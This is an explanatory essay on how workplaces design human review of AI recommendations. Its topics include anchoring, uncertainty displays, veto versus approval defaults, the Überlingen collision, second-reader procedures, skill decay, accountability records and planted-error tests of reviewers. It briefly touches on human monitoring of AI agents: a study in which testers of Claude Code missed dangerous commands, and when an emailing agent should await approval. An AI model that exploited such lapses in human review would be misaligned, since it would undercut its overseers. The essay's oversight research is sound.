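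People can also become attached to their first answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed ten sets of decisions in fields such as medical diagnosis and spotting misinformation. When people's own judgement conflicted with correct AI advice, they adopted the advice only 34% of the time. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists saw their earlier reading of a mammogram next to the AI's output. The paper warns that the trainees were reassessing an answer that had already anchored them.

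A plant could ask the operator to judge first, before she sees the AI's recommendation, only where this is likely to help. She could do so during start-up, when she is more reliable than the AI, if the reactor allows enough time. In steady running, she could see the recommendation immediately.

### Showing evidence and uncertainty

Once the recommendation is on the screen, the operator needs a quick way to check it. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. At the chemical plant, two thermometer readings side by side would make checking easy enough, because the operator can see in a second that they disagree. A paragraph about how the AI weighed forty measurements would take too much effort to check.

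Separate accuracy figures for steady running and start-up would help her more than a single average. The AI could also display its confidence in each recommendation, but it can't indicate uncertainty about a fault it has not detected. One of the simple designs in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment displayed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain, and participants did no better with it than with the explanation alone.

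An AI system can also withhold advice when it has little to add. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants are told beforehand that the AI will advise only when it judges its input beneficial, and are then checked for understanding. The AI advises them on six of eight tasks and sometimes withholds advice that would have been right. Such a briefing may not be enough in a hospital. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment also knew that a missing prediction did not rule out a disease, yet they missed more treatments. The plant's screen should at least distinguish "no cut needed" from "no recommendation".

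Another option is to show which actions are safe instead of recommending one. According to *Solution space path planning* (2026), the air traffic control centre in Maastricht introduced a display in 2024 that marks the limits within which a controller can safely redirect an aircraft. A similar display at the plant could show how much the feed must fall to keep the reactor below its temperature limit, with and without the second coolant pump. The operator could then modify a recommendation without guessing whether 5% was enough. However, the paper also notes that people who choose within such limits often don't find the best solution.

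### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Operators may also judge a recommendation by how closely it resembles what they would have done. Air traffic controllers, for example, usually have several good ways to keep two aircraft a safe distance apart. They can turn either one left or right, and pass it in front of or behind the other.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, tested 16 professional controllers with a decision aid that appeared to solve such conflicts automatically. Half of its solutions were actually replays of the controller's own solutions from an earlier simulation, according to Leonardo Times. The rest were a colleague's different but workable solutions. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often and responded to them faster. Even so, they rejected 61 of 256 replays (23.8%), according to TU Delft's *MUFASA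 2*.

A rejection is therefore weak evidence that an operator has found something wrong. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, a 2015 follow-up by Westin, Borst and Hilburn with 14 Swedish controllers, examined why controllers had rejected their own work. Nine trainees accepted 77.8% of solutions that matched their own style and 66.7% of those that did not. There were only 18 solutions of each kind, so the difference is two decisions and could easily be chance.

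Five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 solutions, whether or not the solutions matched their style. Two participants agreed that they had accepted advice they disagreed with. The researchers could not establish why the earlier group had rejected its own solutions. Those controllers may have been inconsistent, since some controllers solved the same conflict differently on different occasions, or they may have distrusted automation. Participants rated identical solutions as slightly safer when the label attributed them to a person.

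In a later experiment, reported in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues gave 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden more ways to respond. The controllers could accept a recommended turn, adjust it by a few degrees, reverse its direction or change the aircraft's altitude instead, and those in Sweden could also reject the recommendation. The recommendations followed the controller's own style, the group's average style, or a model that optimised safety and distance without regard to anyone's style.

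Matching recommendations to the controller's style did not always help. In both Swedish scenarios, controllers generally accepted personal recommendations unchanged and often altered the optimised ones, but controllers in one Italian scenario did the reverse. The optimised model aimed for a gap between aircraft of about 7 nautical miles in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden, and controllers tended to respond better when this target was close to the gap they usually left. The personal models were also crude, because each controller had supplied too little data to train one properly.

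Explaining the recommendations did not increase acceptance. If anything, controllers who preferred a different gap liked the advice less when the screen showed what the AI was aiming for. The researchers conclude that an explanation should help people decide whether the advice suits the situation, which will sometimes mean rejecting it. A developer who judges explanations by how many recommendations people accept could remove the most useful explanations.

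Matching an AI's recommendations to the operator's own solutions has practical advantages, because mathematically optimised routes can look erratic to controllers and be hard to give as spoken instructions (*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, 2026). But an AI that copies the operator also copies her mistakes, so it offers little protection against them. Westin, Borst and Hilburn suggest starting with familiar solutions and introducing better ones as trust grows. This could backfire if operators have stopped checking by the time the solutions change. Letting operators set their preferred gap between aircraft, within safe limits, would avoid that problem.

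### What silence means and how long it takes

An operator's silence leaves the feed alone under an approval design but cuts it under a veto design, so the better choice depends on which result costs less. Let *p* be the probability that a recommended cut is necessary. As before, *N* is the cost of a needless cut and *M* the cost of failing to make a necessary one. Silence costs the plant *pM* on average under approval and (1 − *p*)*N* under veto. The veto design is therefore the better default if

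*p* > *N*/(*N* + *M*)

With the earlier values of *N* = 1 and *M* = 10, the threshold is 9.1%, so the plant should let the cut go ahead when nobody responds, even if most recommended cuts turn out to be needless. For the email to a professor, if sending a bad message is five times as harmful as delaying a good one, the threshold is 83%, and an agent that is less than 83% sure the message is good should wait for approval. The calculation covers only cases in which nobody responds. If a veto design makes operators less attentive, the plant also has to count the errors they would otherwise have caught.

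A third possibility is for the system to take a small step that the operator can reverse. It might cut the feed by 3% at once and ask her about the other 7%. This gives her more time to decide, but it would not help with an action such as sending an email, which cannot be done in part.

The length of the veto countdown should depend on how many decisions arrive together. Suppose four reactors each produce a recommendation at the same moment, the operator needs 40 seconds to check each one, and the countdown lasts 60 seconds. She can finish one check and half of another before all four cuts go ahead. She needs 160 seconds to check all four. If the reactors can't wait that long, the plant needs more staff or must accept that the system will make some cuts unchecked, in which case the plant shouldn't claim that she reviewed those cuts.

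Silence is also ambiguous, because the operator may have agreed, been away from the desk or been working on another alarm. If the log records all of these as "accepted", it will include decisions she never made. A button marked "seen, let it proceed" would let her record her agreement, and the system could then log silence as "no response".

### When pilots must follow the machine

Sometimes a person has no time to weigh the advice. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks other aircraft through their radio transponders. If a collision may be less than a minute away, TCAS gives the pilots a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew climbs while the other descends.

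On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo jet were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller noticed late and told the passenger jet to descend. Seconds later, the passenger jet's collision avoidance system issued an advisory to climb, and the cargo jet's system issued one to descend. The cargo crew followed their advisory, but the passenger jet's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing about either advisory. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

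The controller was working alone at two screens, and maintenance had disabled equipment that might have warned him earlier. The rules then were incomplete and partly contradictory about whether a crew should follow the controller or the resolution advisory. International rules now require pilots to follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

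This rule makes sense because the safety of one crew's choice depends on what the other crew does. A crew that climbs on the system's advice can expect the other aircraft to descend. A crew that instead follows its own judgement, or the controller's, breaks that coordination, even if its decision would have been reasonable in isolation. The system also has more recent information about the other aircraft than the controller, whose radar picture is seconds old and who may not know what the system has advised.

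The US Air Force has gone further with a system that takes over the controls of a fighter aircraft when it is about to crash into the ground. Even giving the pilot time to veto the takeover would use up the time needed to save the aircraft. The National Academies committee reports that the system has been credited with saving several lives but may also make pilots complacent.

Neither case justifies telling doctors or judges to obey an AI system. A doctor usually has minutes or days to decide, and no second machine depends on her following the recommendation. She may also know things about the patient that the system doesn't, while a pilot with twenty seconds left is unlikely to know anything useful that the system lacks. An employer who wants to narrow an operator's authority should have to show that the situation resembles the cockpit in these respects and that the system is reliable in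 those situations. The operator then needs a clear rule about which instruction to follow, because the Überlingen crew received two conflicting instructions and had no settled way to choose.

### Asking for a reason

Many systems ask the operator for a reason when she rejects a recommendation. Her answer can capture information that only she has and that would otherwise be lost. If operators keep writing "pump back in ten minutes", the plant's engineers will learn that they should connect the AI to the maintenance log.

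If only rejections require a reason, as in Kentucky's courts, accepting a recommendation becomes easier than rejecting it. A reason as short as "flight risk" also shows little about whether the judge thought about the defendant.

When hospital prescribing software warns that two drugs may interact, it may ask the doctor to choose a reason from a menu before she can dismiss the warning. Menu choices are quick to make and easy to count, but a busy doctor may choose whatever is at the top. The hospital therefore has to compare the reasons with patients' records to find out whether they were true. If a doctor chose "will monitor", for example, the hospital can check whether anyone ordered a blood test.

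A useful reason refers to something another person can check. "Second pump due at 14:10" is a better reason than "clinical judgement" or "operator preference". The plant could ask the operator for one such fact when she rejects a recommendation, and for a random sample of those she accepts. In an emergency, she should be able to act first and explain afterwards.

### Bringing in a second person

Employers can also ask someone else to settle disagreements between the operator and the AI. Berger and colleagues examined a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides between them, also without seeing the AI's answer.

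Suppose each operator is right with probability *h*ₚ on a yes-or-no question, the AI is right with probability *p*, and all three make their mistakes independently. The final answer is right if at least two of them are right, which happens with probability

*h*ₚ² + 2*h*ₚ(1 − *h*ₚ)*p*

If the operators are right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, the result is right 92.8% of the time, which is better than either an operator or the AI alone. The plant needs the second operator in 26% of cases. With the same operators, though, the procedure beats the AI alone only if the AI is right less than about 94% of the time. When two operators who are each right 80% of the time agree, their combined odds of being right are 16 to 1, so they shouldn't outvote an AI whose odds are better than that.

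A misleading case can fool everyone, so real mistakes are not independent. Berger and colleagues therefore used more than 41,000 actual judgements by 1,229 people. They combined each person's unaided answers with the AI's and other people's, then compared the combined answers with those of people who had received AI advice. The combined answers were more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall.

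| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy compared with ordinary AI advice | 10.4 points higher | 11.9 points lower |
| Person with AI advice ended up right after a disagreement | 34% | 80% |
| Second person ended up right after a disagreement | 71% | 47% |

The second person was much better at confirming the AI's correct answers but worse at stopping its wrong ones. The procedure had higher average accuracy because the AI was right in 77% of cases. That advantage would disappear if a mistake did about three times as much harm when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Where the main concern is rare, dangerous recommendations, a plant should not adopt the procedure because of its average accuracy.

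The share of cases that need a second opinion also varies. People and AI disagreed in 22% of cases in one dataset and 49% in another. Gains were larger when the second person was highly skilled, so a hospital could reserve the role for senior doctors. But these results don't show that the procedure works as well in a live setting, where the first person might take less care knowing that a colleague will settle any disagreement.

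Breast screening already uses something similar. Two radiologists typically read each mammogram independently, and a further review settles disagreements. In the study *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, by contrast, the second radiologist could see the marks of a first reader, either a colleague or an AI, and could confirm them, dismiss them or add more. The marks show the second radiologist where to look, but the second reading is then no longer independent, as Berger and colleagues' procedure requires it to be.

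### Keeping the skill that overriding needs

All of these designs assume that operators can still do the job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge questioned this in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave operators with the rest, which includes taking over when the automation fails. Operators then have to handle the hardest situations without the everyday practice that would prepare them. Better automation therefore calls for more training, even though it seems to leave operators with less to do.

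Improving the AI at the chemical plant would give the operator less experience of its errors. If it is right 90% of the time, an operator who receives 1,000 recommendations a year gets 100 wrong ones. If it is right 99.5% of the time, she gets five, and they may all be different. The National Academies committee describes research on a related pattern, the "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves results while everything works but makes failures harder to recover from.

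Regular manual work can slow this decline. The committee cites experiments in which periods of manual control kept people more engaged, improved performance and helped them retain their skills. At the plant, the operator could run one reactor by hand for part of each week. If she is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, she will make about five extra errors in every 50 decisions, so she should practise when the reactor is running steadily and errors do little harm. A simulator is better for emergencies, because it can reproduce a failed sensor or a stuck valve as often as she needs.

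Practice also has to include feedback. If nobody tells the operator whether the 5% cut she chose was right, she may repeat the same mistake and get faster at making it.

### A record that supports fair accountability

If the record shows only that the operator accepted or rejected a recommendation, an investigator will find it hard to reconstruct her circumstances after an accident. A fairer record would also show the situation as it appeared to her when she decided.

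| Item | Example from the chemical plant | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Cut the feed by 10%; software version 4.2 | To test whether the AI would recommend the same again |
| What the screen showed | First thermometer and trend; second thermometer hidden behind a menu | To judge whether she could have noticed the error |
| Time available | 60 seconds, with three other alarms active | To separate a careless decision from a rushed one |
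| Response | Changed to 5% after 22 seconds | To compare her action with the advice |
| Reason | "Second pump due at 14:10" | To check what she knew or believed |
| Outcome | Pump started at 14:31; relief valve opened at 14:26 | To establish what followed and whether her reason held up |

In this example, the record points to the maintenance log and the hidden thermometer as well as to the operator. It would be even more informative if she had entered a judgement before seeing the advice. Without that first answer, nobody can tell whether an operator who agreed with the AI followed it or reached the same conclusion independently. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measures reliance by comparing people's first predictions with their final ones.

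The plant should record outcomes for accepted recommendations as well as overridden ones, or it will miss the mistakes people make by agreeing. It should also keep a history of who set the veto window and staffing levels. Otherwise, a detailed record of the operator's clicks could make her easier to blame while leaving out the people who designed her job.

If records are detailed, operators who expect managers to use every pause against them may write their reasons defensively or stop departing from the AI's advice. The plant could reduce this risk by limiting who can see individual records and using combined figures for routine reviews.

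### Planting errors to test the whole arrangement

Even a good record can't show how many wrong recommendations nobody noticed. To estimate the share an operator catches, the plant could run a simulator session that mixes 20 wrong recommendations with 200 right ones, which is close to the normal error rate. If the operator rejected 12 of the wrong ones and 6 of the right ones, she would have caught 60% of the errors and wrongly rejected 3% of the right recommendations.

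| | Result | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations caught (*h*) | 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| Right recommendations rejected (*f*) | 6 of 200 | 3% | 1.4% to 6.4% |

The confidence interval is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. On the best estimates, she is 20 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, well above the ratio of 9 she needs when the AI is right 90% of the time. But if she truly overrides 39% of wrong recommendations and 6.4% of right ones, the ratio is only about 6, and her overrides make the plant's decisions worse. A colleague who caught 15 of the 20 errors might be no better than she is.

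With 100 planted errors and 60 caught, the interval for *h* would narrow to between 50% and 69%. Including 100 errors at a realistic rate takes about 1,000 recommendations. The plant could reach that number sooner by pooling several operators' results, but it would then learn the crew's average *h* rather than any one operator's.

The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If they are all absurd, such as a recommendation to double the feed in an overheating reactor, she will catch nearly all of them and the test will overstate her ability to catch real errors. If half of all recommendations in the test are wrong, she will probably be more suspicious than on a normal shift. Some errors should come late in a long session, since the people testing Claude Code missed many more of the dangerous commands after 50 earlier requests. In a live plant, the software must also block any planted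 recommendation she accepts, and staff should know that such tests take place.

The plant could use the same method to compare designs, with operators judging first on a randomly chosen half of the simulated shifts and seeing the recommendation immediately on the rest. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in *h* from 60% to 75%, the plant would need about 150 planted errors under each design.
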